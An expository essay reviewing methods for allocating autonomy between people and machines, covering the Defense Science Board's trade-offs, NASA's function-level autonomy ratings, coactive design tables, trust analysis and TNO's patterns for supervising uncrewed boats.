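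The Board gives no case from the field for this trade-off, but the cargo ship can illustrate it. The software plans a route at departure and afterwards checks only that the ship is on the route and on time. The destination port then closes because of a strike. Both checks still pass, so the ship keeps sailing towards a port that cannot receive it. When the operator finds out and names another port, the software changes the last leg of the route without accounting for the new channel being too shallow at low tide.

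This story contains all three of the Board's warning signs: people or software miss early indications of trouble, the system follows a plan that no longer fits, and hasty replanning misses important constraints. The proposed remedy is software that represents the purpose of a plan, monitors whether the plan still serves it, and uses more computing power when that is uncertain. A ship designed this way could be efficient on most days and thorough when the plan is in doubt. Its designers would still have to decide how much uncertainty should trigger a review, because reconsidering everything at each small deviation would remove the gain in efficiency.

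### Centralised against distributed action

Keeping a task in one unit avoids handing it over. Spreading it across several can achieve more, but the units then have to coordinate. Armed drones show a benefit of keeping a task in one unit. In most crewed operations, one aircraft found the target and another struck it. The Board describes how putting both functions on one drone removed the delay between them, which mattered when a target might disappear within moments. The Board does not present this as an example of the trade-off. It mentions only stealth missions, where a vehicle may need more autonomy on board.

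The same choice arises among the machines. If one controller directs a group of drones, the group depends on that controller and on the radio links to it. The drones can instead bid for tasks in an auction, which requires no central controller but takes a lot of communication.

If commanders micromanage individual vehicles, that is a sign they have centralised too much. When action is distributed, the vehicles may go unused because coordination takes too much effort or because people distrust them without good reason. People may also trust the vehicles too much and be surprised, or lose track of what all the vehicles are doing and miss the side effects of an order.

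### Local against global views

Autonomous vehicles let people see more places, and in more detail, than they can pay attention to. Detail can also come at the expense of context, since a camera that zooms in on a doorway cannot show the road leading to it. An officer who would have understood a scene at a glance may instead have to piece it together from several screens, which is slow and prone to error.

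The Board reports that the growth in data from the Predator, a large surveillance drone, led to a 30% increase in the number of analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. Most surveillance footage shows nothing of interest, so 5% could be about right if it included what the soldiers needed. The Board does not report how much of the information soldiers needed reached them in time, which matters more. It also lists no separate warning signs here, though slower decisions and missed events are obvious ones.

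The Board's report also uses the names of this trade-off and the previous one inconsistently. Its opening definitions say that "impact" is about making near and distant information visible, and that "perspectives" is about concentrating or distributing action. The table and the detailed discussion swap these meanings. The roboticist Robin Murphy, who co-chaired the task force, later gave a briefing on it, *Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems and HADR*. Its framework diagram still uses older names, including "perspicuity" for the views and "effectivity" for the distribution of action. The mix-up was probably an editing slip when the names changed. Designers can avoid this confusion by naming the two sides of each trade-off.

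### Short-term against long-term goals

A unit that pursues its immediate goal can damage a larger goal, for example by striking a target quickly and hitting friendly troops. The Board argues that giving the machine suitable responsibilities builds trust and lets people concentrate on the mission as a whole. It lists four warning signs: friendly-fire incidents that people could have avoided, failures that investigators attribute to human error, too much or too little trust among those who monitor the system's safe limits, and units that shift risk or blame onto one another.

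Its example is the Predator's take-off and landing. The Board writes that automating these could reduce 30% of the operating costs, though it is unclear whether this means eliminating the whole 30%. The figure is useful, but it concerns who performs a function and does not show a conflict between goals.

The Board describes a better example elsewhere. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the armed forces urgently needed drones and put prototypes into service before finishing formal operational testing. The drones proved valuable, and troops found unplanned uses for them. But spare parts were often unavailable, training was immature, and nobody had worked out how to staff the systems. Meeting the short-term goal at the expense of later costs may well have been the right decision, but an explicit record would have shown those costs to the people who had to budget for them.

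### Whether the five are laws

The five trade-offs probably come from earlier research by David Woods, a member of the task force, and Robert Hoffman. *Beyond Simon's Slice* (Hoffman and Woods, 2011) describes five fundamental trade-offs in "macrocognitive work systems", in which people and intelligent machines continually depend on each other to make sense of events, change plans and coordinate. It claims that the trade-offs set boundaries for every such system. *How Human Adaptive Systems Balance Fundamental Trade-offs* (Woods, 2013) goes further and says that the five limit the performance of all human adaptive systems.

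These five trade-offs are claims about a Pareto frontier that no technology can remove. But Hoffman and Woods describe them as the trade-offs "identified to date", so there may be others, and Woods acknowledges that complexity theorists are still looking for a formal theory to unify such trade-offs.

It is hard to see what could refute the claim in this form. A law would have to specify how much resilience a system must lose for a given gain in optimality. Without measures of both, anyone can explain a design that improves both by saying that the old design was below the limit, and often that will be true. The Board names no loss from automating the Predator's landing, and it found that the military was neglecting several proven functions, such as automatic return to base when the radio link fails. If the Board is right, some of the designs in use were dominated, and a fundamental limit did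 not hold them back.

Other researchers have made different lists. Del Giudice and Crespi (2018), in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, start from four properties of any system that pursues goals: performance, efficiency, robustness and flexibility. The trade-off between performance and robustness is close to the Board's first, but none of the four properties corresponds to centralised or distributed action. Markolf, Helmrich and colleagues, in *Balancing efficiency and resilience objectives in pursuit of sustainable infrastructure transformations*, say that the tension between efficiency and resilience in infrastructure seems under-explored. They say only that the two are "often at odds", which is easier to defend than saying they always are.

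The five are more useful as questions. The Board itself recommended turning such principles into a set of questions for designers to ask at the start of a project and throughout it. A company that wants one person to supervise several cargo ships might ask:

- What does a ship do in conditions that its planners did not expect?
- How would anyone find out that its plan no longer makes sense?
- If two ships need help at once, who decides which comes first?
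- Can the operator examine one ship closely without losing track of the others?
- Who will bear the costs that this year's savings leave for later?

None of these needs a law behind it, and a company that cannot answer the third has found a real problem.

### A framework without units

Under the framework, designers should make their trade-offs visible, but they are given no scale for measuring them. The Board says that balancing optimality and resilience requires a formal measure of brittleness, but does not supply one. Murphy likewise calls for new methods to quantify design trade-offs, resilience and coordination overhead. Two teams could therefore disagree about whether the same drone is too brittle and have no agreed way to settle the question.

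Murphy's diagram includes small graphs of performance against variation from normal conditions, which suggest a way to measure brittleness. Engineers could test a ship's steering in steadily stronger winds and record how steeply its performance falls. A steep fall would mean a brittle design. However, this works only for kinds of variation that somebody thought to test. A ship that handles every wind speed smoothly may still fail when a fishing fleet switches off its transponders, and such surprises are the main reason to want resilience.

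The Board's table is also incomplete because it lists one benefit and one harm per row instead of the gains and losses of each alternative. The fitness row gives the benefit of an optimal design but leaves out the benefit of a resilient one. In most of the other rows, the benefit is what designers gain by striking the right balance, which doesn't help them find that balance.

The warning signs are more concrete, but nearly all of them appear only once people are using the system. For example, reviewers cannot observe during a design review that staffing costs more than promised. They could still use the list by asking for forecasts, such as the number of people each patrol will need if demand doubles, and comparing these with what happens later.

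### What became of the framework

Husar and Stracener, in *Autonomous System Reference Framework and Early Design Decisions* (2014), tried to supply the missing mathematics. They drew ten requirements from the Board's text, including that the framework should show how a system's autonomy changes over a mission and how sensitive the result is to each input. They then defined system autonomy as a function of machine automation and human interaction:

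SA = F(MA, HI)

Here SA is system autonomy, MA is machine automation and HI is human interaction. On a chart with MA on one axis and HI on the other, each design is an arrow from the origin, and the arrow's length is the design's system autonomy. A design whose arrow is shorter than a minimum length cannot meet all the mission's objectives. Adding automation or human interaction makes the arrow longer.

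This brings people into the calculation, as the Board wanted. But a drone that depends entirely on its operator can have as long an arrow as one that needs no operator. The length therefore seems to measure what people and machine can do together, and "autonomy" is a misleading name for it. The formula also has no term for brittleness or the effort of coordination. Two designs could share the same point on the chart even if one failed at the first unexpected event and the other adapted.

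The US defence department made at least nominal use of the framework. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing by the head of the department's working group on autonomy research, lists the three views on a single slide. It then divides most of a $149 million research budget among four areas of technology: machine perception and reasoning, interaction between people and machines, teams of autonomous systems, and testing. The briefing includes among the hard research problems how to make on-board autonomy balance conflicting measures of performance. Software would then manage the conflict during a mission, whereas the Board wanted people to confront it when they designed the system. A research budget is also poor evidence of whether officials asked about the trade-offs before approving programmes, as the Board had recommended.

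Woods has since turned to AI agents, asking in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (2025) how to design them to collaborate well when something disrupts the work.

Murphy applied the framework to the search after the Champlain Towers South apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida. Squads from several agencies worked around the clock and made about 600 drone flights. They mostly chose a general-purpose drone that was reliable, easy to carry and recharge, and cheap enough to lose, rather than a model with the most advanced automatic obstacle avoidance. Only the mapping flights were autonomous, and people still had to process the maps by hand. Preparing the data and sharing it quickly proved harder than flying.

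Murphy thinks the more advanced model improved one capability without improving the system. Better obstacle avoidance would have helped with a part of the job that was already going well. The framework explains the squads' choice well, though they made it without using the framework. Murphy, who calls the framework a good start, also helped write it.

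## Rating how much autonomy each function should have

*Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* (Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, 2003) describes a tool that gives each function of a spacecraft a numerical level of autonomy. The Defense Science Board's questions for designers, which came nine years later, included no such ratings. Proud, Hart and Mrozinski were engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center, developing flight-management software for a planned crewed vehicle called the Orbital Space Plane, and people kept asking them "How autonomous should the system be?" Most of the research they read assumed that complete autonomy was the goal and tested how clever a finished machine was, so it didn't help them much before they had built one.

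NASA had previously left most decisions to flight controllers on the ground. During Apollo, computers were too slow and the deadline for the Moon landing was too close to automate more. Changing this for the Shuttle would have cost too much. The new vehicle needed more automation because some emergencies would require split-second decisions, and because NASA wanted to be able to launch it empty as a rescue craft.

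The tool works in five steps:

1. Split the system into functions.
2. Classify each function as observe, orient, decide or act.
3. Answer 35 questions about the function.
4. Convert the answers into two levels between 1 and 8, one for trust and one for costs and benefits.
5. Take the lower level as the design target, or work on whatever is keeping it low.

### The OODA loop

The four types of function come from the OODA loop, which US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised in the 1970s as a strategy for fighter pilots. A pilot observes what is happening, orients by working out what it means, decides what to do, acts, and then observes the result. In the NASA tool, observe functions gather and filter data, orient functions analyse the data and produce options, decide functions rank the options, and act functions carry out the chosen one.

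These types closely resemble the four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. Proud and colleagues preferred Boyd's version because it adds feedback and implicit control. Feedback means a decision can lead to another observation or analysis instead of an action. Implicit control means some activity continues in the background without a new decision. On a spacecraft, the guidance software keeps flying the planned course unless a person or another program intervenes, so the flight manager has to go through the whole loop only when something has gone wrong or soon will.

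Sorting functions into four types loses part of Boyd's idea. He wrote beside his diagram that orientation shapes what people observe as well as what they decide, and that the whole loop runs continuously. A crew member who took no part in the analysis may not know which readings to look at, and separate ratings for observing and orienting won't show this dependence.

### What changes from level to level

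Each type of function has its own scale, from level 1, where the human is fully responsible, to level 8, where the computer is. The engineers started from Sheridan's ten levels but separated making a decision from carrying it out.

| Level | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person ranks the options without help. | Only the person can act. |
| 2 | The person ranks them and can use the computer as a tool. | The person acts, with the computer as a backup. |
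| 3 | Both rank them, and the person's ranking takes priority. | The computer acts if the person approves. |
| 4 | Both rank them, and the computer's ranking takes priority. | The computer acts unless the person vetoes it within a fixed time. |
| 5 | The computer ranks them and shows all results and reasons. | As at level 4, but the time allowed depends on the situation. |
| 6 | The computer shows a shortlist with reasons. | The computer acts, informs the person and allows an override afterwards. |
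| 7 | The computer shows a shortlist without reasons. | As at level 6, but the computer informs the person only if the context requires it. |
| 8 | The computer shows nothing. | The computer acts and allows no intervention. |

For act functions, the most important change is between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, a person can stop an action before it happens. The ship whose operator has 20 seconds to veto a turn, for example, is at level 4. At levels 6 and 7, a person can override an action only afterwards, which is of little use if nobody can undo it.

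The observe and orient scales largely describe what the person sees. At observe level 4, the computer displays all the data and highlights what is relevant, while at level 5 it displays only filtered data. At orient level 6, it shows all its results, while at level 7 it shows only those that meet programmed conditions. Level 5 on one scale does not imply the same cost or training as level 5 on another.

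### Why trust and cost have separate limits

The first version of the questionnaire combined all the answers into a single level. Proud and colleagues realised that this ignored the difference between how far people would trust a function and how far automating it was worth the money. If users trusted a function only up to level 3 but automating it would pay off up to level 7, an average would recommend level 5, which the users would not accept. The engineers therefore calculated two limits and took the lower:

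design target = min(trust limit, cost-benefit limit)

If trust is the lower limit, designers can build to that level or try to raise it with test projects and training. If the cost-benefit limit is lower, more trust will not help, but designers can build to that limit or find a way to automate the function more cheaply or with greater benefit.

The questions about trust cover, for example, whether developers can design for every possibility before the deadline, whether the function has run automatically before, and whether users would understand it well enough to know when to override it. The questions about costs and benefits cover the time available, how critical the function is to safety, the lines of code needed and the mental work that automation would save. People answer most questions on a five-point scale from low to high. A high rating favours more autonomy on some questions and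 less on others, so that people cannot easily steer the result.

### The decision to abort on the launch pad

A pad abort gets the crew away from a failing rocket before lift-off. The NASA team split it into four functions: monitoring for danger, evaluating the situation, deciding whether to abort (a "decide" function) and carrying out the abort.

Examples printed beside the questions show some of the probable answers for the decision to abort. The decision is highly critical to crew safety, and it is highly repetitive because something has to keep checking whether an abort is necessary. A person would need a lot of training to decide without a computer, and the crew might need to be able to override the computer's choice.

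A spreadsheet used the team's answers to calculate a trust limit of 5.84 and a cost-benefit limit of 6.50. The target is the lower of the two, so trust limits this function to 5.84. That falls between level 5, where the computer would rank the options and show all its results and reasons, and level 6, where it would show a shortlist with reasons. If the team raised trust, it could increase the target to 6.50, the cost-benefit limit.

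The team gives no rule for rounding. The closest level to 5.84 is 6, but that exceeds the trust limit. The engineers had also not calibrated the scoring, so a result of 5 might not correspond to level 5 on the scale. They warn that, until they calibrated it, the results could mainly show which functions should be more autonomous than others.

### Results for the flight-management prototype

The team rated 137 functions for its prototype. Every target fell between 2.88 and 6.87, so the tool recommended neither fully manual nor fully automatic operation for any function. Grouping the published results by flight phase gives this table:

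| Phase | Functions | Average target | Trust was the lower limit | Cost-benefit was the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 55 | 4.8 | 39 | 15 |
| Ascent | 23 | 5.5 | 21 | 2 |
| Orbit | 33 | 4.2 | 9 | 23 |
| Entry | 26 | 4.4 | 16 | 10 |

The two limits were equal for one function before launch and one in orbit.

Automation is worth more during ascent because people have so little time, so trust is usually the limit on autonomy. In orbit, people have more time, and the cost-benefit limit is usually lower than the trust limit. A programme that spent its money on winning the crew's trust could therefore raise most of the ascent targets but few of the orbit ones. A single level for the whole vehicle would hide this difference, which is the most useful information the tool provides. Engineers still propose whole-vehicle levels for a different purpose. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*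 (2025) describes six, meant to characterise broadly how much autonomy technology a spacecraft has.

Proud and colleagues say that the tool gave the results they expected, such as more automation in ascent than in orbit. This is only weak confirmation, because respondents were asked how much time is available and knew that ascent is fast. Proud and colleagues also report that decide functions tended to be the least autonomous in each phase. Their numbers do not quite support this, since observe functions average lower (4.0) than decide functions (4.6), although the two are rated on different scales and are not strictly comparable.

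### What the weights conceal

Proud and colleagues publish the questionnaire without its answers and omit the weights that turn answers into levels. Readers can see that the pad abort decision scored 5.84, but they cannot check how that score was calculated or which answer affected it most.

The results suggest that the scoring contains at least two hidden decisions. Of the 30 observe functions, 29 have a trust limit of exactly 4.00, whether they monitor for a pad abort or collect data about the vehicle. None of the 54 orient functions has a trust limit above 6.00, and 13 have exactly that value. Level 4 is the highest observe level at which the computer still shows people all the data, and level 6 is the highest orient level at which it still shows them all its results. The team may have set these ceilings so that people could see everything. That would be a defensible design decision about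 human control, but the paper never mentions it.

For some questions, it is also unclear whether a higher rating should favor more automation or less. The questionnaire asks how critical a function is to crew safety, but a critical function could need more automation because people are too slow, or less because the crew should have the final say. Engineers could reasonably disagree about this, and the spreadsheet applies one interpretation without making that choice visible to them.

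Taking the lower limit can also mean that an important answer has no effect on the target. The question about available time counts towards the cost-benefit limit, but the trust limit is lower for the pad abort decision. The target would therefore stay at 5.84 even if the crew had half as much time to decide. The method also sets no minimum level of autonomy for functions that will fail unless the computer performs them, so a designer would have to identify those separately.

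The two limits also overlap. A function that is hard to design is trusted less because the developers may get it wrong, and it costs more because it takes longer to design. Needing a lot of testing can also both reduce trust and raise costs. The lower of the two limits may therefore be a less reliable guide than it seems to whether trust or money is the real obstacle.

Proud and colleagues acknowledge that personal bias could affect the answers, and suggest averaging the results from several people with the right mix of backgrounds. But an average can hide a useful disagreement. If the operators' answers give level 3 and the programmers' answers give level 7, the team should find out why before it builds anything at level 5.

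They modelled the questionnaire on the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate how an aircraft handles. Crocker, in *A Technique for the Assessment of Flight Operability Characteristics*, explains that Cooper-Harper scores became formal requirements for aircraft after people found the ratings repeatable and could relate them predictably to design features. In 2003 the NASA tool had not yet met either condition.

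### Building two functions at the recommended level

Jeremy Hart, one of the tool's designers, later tested its recommendations in his master's thesis at Texas A&M University, *Methodology for Prototyping Increased Levels of Automation for Spacecraft Rendezvous Functions* (2007). By then, NASA had renamed it the Function-specific Level of Autonomy and Automation Tool (FLOAAT) and was applying it to the Crew Exploration Vehicle. The new version has two scales (Hart, 2007). A five-level "autonomy" scale rates how authority is divided between the ground and the vehicle, including its crew, and an eight-level "automation" scale rates how it is divided between people and computers. A decision that an astronaut makes without help from the ground or a computer therefore rates high on autonomy and low on automation.

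In a 2005 pilot study, NASA used the tool to write 21 requirements for rendezvous and docking. One requirement had said that the vehicle's "systems" would decide whether to keep to the planned trajectory, without specifying whether that meant the crew or the computer. The tool recommended level 4, at which both decide and the computer's answer takes priority. Making people state who decides is clearly useful, even if they disagree with the recommended level.

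Hart chose two functions that Shuttle flight controllers performed at level 2 and for which the tool recommended level 4. He built both with fuzzy logic, which can handle rules of thumb whose conditions are only partly true.

The first function works out how long a spacecraft can delay an engine burn and which of two methods to use for the late burn. A flight controller does this by running a program repeatedly, which takes at least a few minutes. For the planned trajectory, the prototype took about five seconds per method. It found maximum delays of 109 and 58 seconds and recommended the method with the longer delay. In 100 further simulations with varied starting positions and speeds, all its solutions met the limit on the spacecraft's distance from the space station. A person could check the answer and replace it, so the prototype reached level 4.

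The second function judges whether the spacecraft will be in a good enough position to begin its final approach. A person still had to rate the accuracy of the navigation data and decide how to respond to the prototype's severity score. Hart concluded that the function as a whole had stayed at level 2, although part of it had reached level 4. Feedback on the prototype suggested that controllers accept some positions outside the limits he had based it on.

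Hart nevertheless concludes that the tool's recommended level is accurate, which is generous because only one of the two functions reached it. Building that function at level 4 shows that the level is feasible, but Hart did not test whether level 3 or 5 would work better. He had also chosen functions with detailed written procedures and existing trajectory software, which probably made them easier to automate than most. The failure is more informative than the success because it showed that a function may depend on a judgement nobody knows how to quantify. Hart recommends that later versions of the tool take this into account.

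He thought the first function could probably move to a higher level once users had learned to trust it. Bonasso, Kortenkamp and colleagues (2008) took this approach further at Johnson Space Center with software that lets people adjust how each step of a procedure is carried out and gradually increase the system's autonomy. Designers then do not have to predict trust as precisely, but they have to build and test more than one way of working.

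### Whether the levels add up to a workable job

The four pad abort functions have these targets:

| Function | Type | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Observe | 4.00 |
| Evaluation | Orient | 5.74 |
| Decision | Decide | 5.84 |
| Execution | Act | 6.63 |

The first three targets all show the person something: the data, the analysis, and the ranked options with reasons. But at act levels 6 and 7, the computer aborts first and allows an override only afterwards, when the capsule may already have left the rocket. Together, the four levels mean that the computer alone can decide to abort, and the person may never have time to use the explanations. This may be the right design for an emergency that develops in seconds, but it isn't clear from any single rating.

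Workload can add up unnoticed in the same way. The questionnaire covers how much mental work automating one function would save, but not what else the person is doing at the time. All 17 observe functions before launch have a target of 4, so each would show people all its data and leave them to decide what matters most. One such display is reasonable, but 17 could be too many unless several people share them. Similarly, if a failure triggers six actions at once and the crew have the same 20 seconds to veto any of them, they have just over three seconds to consider each one.

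Crocker reports that in the early days of the International Space Station, controllers had to send hundreds of commands a day just to keep communications working, because the on-board processors could not select and track relay satellites well enough by themselves. Each command was a small task, but together they took up a lot of the controllers' time and left the station open to human error.

A team could look for such problems by listing everything each person would have to watch, approve or veto during the same few minutes, and then rating some functions again. When Proud and colleagues describe setting levels as iterative, they mean raising the lower limit of one function at a time. Their procedure divides the crew's job into functions and has no step for considering those functions together.

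## Mapping how people and machines depend on each other

Allocating functions one at a time can hide how people and machines work together. A helmsman who steers while a colleague watches for rocks has a different job from one who steers alone, but a list of functions would show the same entry for both. Some design methods therefore begin with how team members could help, check and correct each other.

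### Who can do each step, and who can help

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, present such a method for robots that work closely with people. They call a dependency between team members hard if the work can't go ahead without a teammate's help. For example, a robot that can lift up to 50 pounds needs a partner for anything heavier. A dependency is soft if help is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable, as when someone warns a colleague to watch their step. Designers who only divide up functions will notice hard dependencies, because a required ability is missing, but can easily overlook soft ones. Johnson and colleagues think that handling soft dependencies well often distinguishes great teams from good ones, though they offer this as an observation, without data.

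The designers first break the task into steps and list what each step requires, such as knowledge, skills, sensors, time or battery power. They then consider each way of assigning the roles, and use four colours to rate the member who would perform the step and any member who could support it:

| Colour | For the member performing the step | For a member supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make it more efficient |
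| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do only part of it | Has to help for it to succeed |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

The colours show designers where help is possible. If the performer is yellow, the step will sometimes fail. A yellow supporter can make it more reliable, but a red one can't help.

The designers choose which kinds of help the system will allow, and each choice creates requirements of three types:

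- **Observability:** members can see what they need to know about each other, the task and their surroundings.
- **Predictability:** members can foresee each other's actions well enough to rely on them.
- **Directability:** members can influence what the others do, whether by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot from a 2001 thesis by the roboticist Fong. The robot could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. A person could judge this better. For the person to help, they have to see the obstacle (observability), their answer has to change what the robot does (directability), and the robot has to ask reliably before it goes on (predictability). Fong met all three requirements with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot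 used its own estimate.

The requirements depend on the help that the designers want to allow, so the aim is to provide just enough of each property to support that help. This helps designers decide what to leave off a screen. An operator who may veto a ship's turn needs to see the other vessel and know that the ship always announces a turn before starting it. If the operator is also supposed to improve bad turns, a veto button isn't enough, because it can't make a turn wider or later.

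Help can also create new needs. A guide dog makes up for a blind person's lack of sight, but the person then needs a way to control where the dog goes. Johnson and colleagues therefore ask designers to recheck the whole table after each change to see what else it affected.

### A script that nobody could check

Johnson and some of his co-authors belonged to a team that used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. The competing teams each controlled a simulated humanoid robot remotely, with a delay of at least half a second. In one of the tasks, the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn on a valve. These are four of the steps in picking up the hose, with the team's ratings put into words:

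| Step | Robot | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Take each footstep | Has to do it | Can contribute little, because of the delay |
| Recognise the hose | Cannot do it | Can do it easily |
| Position the hand | Can do it, but not always reliably | Can do it, but not always reliably |
| Check the grasp | Cannot do it | Can do it with a suitable display |

Each row led to a decision. The operator could not catch a stumbling robot, so the team worked hard to make the walking software reliable. It did not write software to recognise the hose, because the operator would always be better at that. The team let either the robot or the operator position the hand, so that one could try if the other failed.

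The table also shows a trade-off in how much of the job to automate. The team recorded a successful attempt at grasping and lifting the hose as a script, which the robot could replay from start to finish. The operator had almost nothing to do, but the script often failed. The last row shows that only the operator could check the grasp, and the script ran without stopping to allow that check.

The team then made the script run one step at a time and display each movement in advance, so that the operator could check the grasp. But after a failure, the operator still had to abandon the script and make a new one, so the final version also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

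The operator used these options often. In the five hose runs of the competition, the team used 50 scripts, and only half ran without intervention. In an average run, the operator paused nine times to check the robot's work and made seven corrections. Eight scripts still failed, but the operator recovered from all eight failures. The final version therefore took far more of the operator's time than the original script, but it let the team rescue a run that had gone wrong.

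In these runs, the operator gave 99% of the arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen. The other 1% moved individual joints, and three of the five runs would have failed without those commands. An engineer who simplified the control panel by looking only at how often people used each control would have removed the joint controls.

The team won with 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up scored 39. Among the nine teams in the published results, it came third for speed and fourth for saving bandwidth. DARPA had limited bandwidth to encourage autonomous solutions, and the team had accepted a penalty for involving the operator so much.

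This is weak evidence for the method. The people who devised the method were on the team, and nobody compared their design with one the same engineers had made without a table. Their walking software or programmers may have been better. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have come up with the same features unaided. The table also didn't prevent the team from building the brittle script, although it accounted well for the script's failure.

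A high score doesn't show that people and machines worked well together. *Who Is Helping Whom?* measured how far players' actions relied on each other in Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together. It found consistently low interdependence in teams that included software agents, although earlier work had called such agents cooperative because they scored well. Low interdependence isn't necessarily a fault, since two competent cooks may do best by keeping out of each other's way. But a designer couldn't tell from the score how the team would manage if one cook stopped working.

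The interdependence table also has gaps. Yellow covers both a robot that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 99%, though designers would want to treat them very differently. Johnson and colleagues also say they do not directly address how to control the overhead of joint activity. As with NASA's ratings, one operator could end up with more tasks than they have time for.

### Whether members are willing and permitted

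A person or machine that could do a step may still not do it. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, extend the method to cover this. They work mainly at Delft University of Technology, and Jonker was also one of the developers of coactive design. For each small task, their table asks three questions about the human working alone, the machine working alone and both working together:

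- Can they do it?
- Will they do it?
- Do external factors, such as rules and resources, allow it?

A single "no" rules that option out. The table then shows which of five arrangements are feasible based on the answers: the human alone, the machine alone, the human with the machine's support, the machine with the human's support, or both having to work together. The designer picks one of the feasible arrangements.

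In the researchers' example, a human and a machine make fries in a kitchen. The machine isn't allowed to hold a knife. The human doesn't know how to fry, is afraid of getting burnt, and doesn't want to peel potatoes alone. Either could wash the potatoes, or they could do it together. They could also peel them together, but only the human can chop and only the machine can fry.

The table therefore shows that nobody can take over the frying if the machine breaks down. Teaching the human to fry might not be enough, since someone who has learned may still be afraid of hot oil. A table that covered only ability, and not willingness, would leave this problem out. The chopping has no backup either, but the obstacle there is a rule, which better software would not remove.

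Willingness can also depend on the role. Someone might happily carry a light box alone, object to carrying it with a robot, and welcome the robot's help with a heavy one. A designer who asked only whether the person was willing to carry boxes would miss these differences.

The question "will it do it?" is harder to apply to machines. Centeio Jorge and colleagues treat both humans and machines as agents that have intentions and can choose what to do. But for most machines in use today, the answer probably depends on what their programmers have told them to do, which the other two questions could cover. The question is more useful for the people in the team, whose preferences designers often overlook.

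### What interviews and a focus group found

Centeio Jorge and colleagues first tried the table on four researchers in human-machine interaction, who worked in pairs on a similar cooking example. Most wanted to use it in their own research. But in that version, participants had to answer separately for each possible role, which meant 24 answers for every task, and they found it overwhelming.

The published version needs only nine because it assumes that if two members can share a task, each can also support the other. This will sometimes be wrong. For example, two people may both be able to carry a stretcher, but neither could help if the other insisted on carrying it alone.

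The researchers then ran an online focus group with two firefighters and three researchers. The firefighters' department already had a robot that could film and put out fires, and a colleague steered it with a tablet. In the exercise, the robot could also move by itself and had to look for people in a burning building that firefighters could not enter. The group had 20 minutes to fill in the table for choosing a route, moving, scanning the rooms and interpreting the scans.

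Much of the discussion was about what the terms meant. The researchers counted 23 remarks about the definitions of the roles, 11 about the subtasks and 10 about the three questions. Participants disagreed, for instance, about how to classify a firefighter steering the robot with a tablet. Some saw this as joint work, but it could also count as the human's work or as human support for the robot. The researchers suggest splitting such a task into choosing the next movement, which both can do, and carrying it out, which only the robot can do.

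The participants did agree on the completed table. Four of the five said it helped with planning, and one said it was a good way to start a discussion. Some of the confusion may have been useful, because a firefighter and a programmer with different ideas of who is driving should find that out before the robot enters a burning building.

Two of them also complained that the table allowed only yes or no answers. One would not use it in situations that change quickly, because the answers can become wrong when circumstances change. For example, a kitchen machine might be allowed to hold a knife when no human is present, so designers would have to answer the questions again for each situation. Centeio Jorge and colleagues see this as a trade-off between usefulness and effort, since every detail that would make the table more informative also has to be filled in.

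The most serious complaint was that the table didn't help participants choose among the feasible arrangements. One asked what difference it would make to give a function to a human or to a machine. The researchers had prepared a second table for this, covering factors such as workload and completion time, but the pilot participants thought the figures would be very hard to obtain. Even the workload of chopping ten potatoes is difficult to estimate. Designers would need another method, such as simulation, to get them.

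Nine participants are enough to show that a table is confusing, but not that it leads to better teams. Nobody used the resulting design to search a building or planned the same search without the table for comparison. The researchers also note that a dominant participant can influence what others in a focus group say.

### Patterns for a fleet of uncrewed boats

A team design pattern describes a whole way of working so that other designers can reuse it. It sets out who does what, what this requires of the people and the machine, and what its authors see as the advantages and disadvantages. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, presents such patterns for naval operators who supervise several uncrewed boats.

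They built on NASA's eight-level scale and gave each level a name. Their first two patterns each used a single level for all four stages of the OODA loop. At level 4, "task delegation", the software proposes tasks and goes ahead with its own choice if the operator doesn't select one in time. At level 6, "goal delegation", the operator sets only the goals and can override the software's actions only afterwards.

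The researchers built an interface for each pattern, and two experts in naval operations tried both in a scenario that grew from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither pattern was clearly better in every situation. The researchers therefore combined them in a mixed pattern:

| Stage | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Gathers, filters and prioritises information | Can open the detailed data |
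| Orient | Suggests what is happening and gives reasons | Can check this against unfiltered data |
| Decide | Ranks possible actions and gives reasons | Can overrule the ranking or create another action |
| Act | Carries out routine manoeuvres, but waits for approval of critical ones | Approves critical actions |

According to the pattern, this arrangement keeps people in control of important actions, responds quickly, preserves the operator's situation awareness and lets one person supervise more boats. Its stated disadvantages are that operators may misunderstand who is in control, that they may rely too much on the software's early filtering and so intervene too late, and that the system takes more work to develop.

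Several of these advantages and disadvantages have the same source. Filtering reduces the operator's workload, so one person can supervise more boats, but it may also cause that person to notice a problem too late. A commander considering a larger fleet for each operator can see both effects on the same page. The pattern gives no quantities, so the commander can't use it to judge whether the fourth boat or the tenth would be too many. The researchers also publish this list only for the mixed pattern, which makes that pattern hard to compare with the uniform ones.

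The main advantage of the mixed pattern is that the software is meant to take critical actions only after human approval. But in Van Tuijn and colleagues' more detailed description of approval, the software may act either when the operator approves or when a visible countdown runs out. An operator busy with another boat could therefore let a critical action go ahead without looking at it. Designers can lock critical tasks so that nobody can switch them to fully automatic execution during the mission, but the countdown would still apply. As with the coding agent about to delete a database, the safer default is usually to do nothing when nobody answers.

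Writing patterns down is useful because a reviewer can find such a contradiction before anyone builds the boats. The contradiction also shows that a list of advantages can mislead if nobody checks it against the details.

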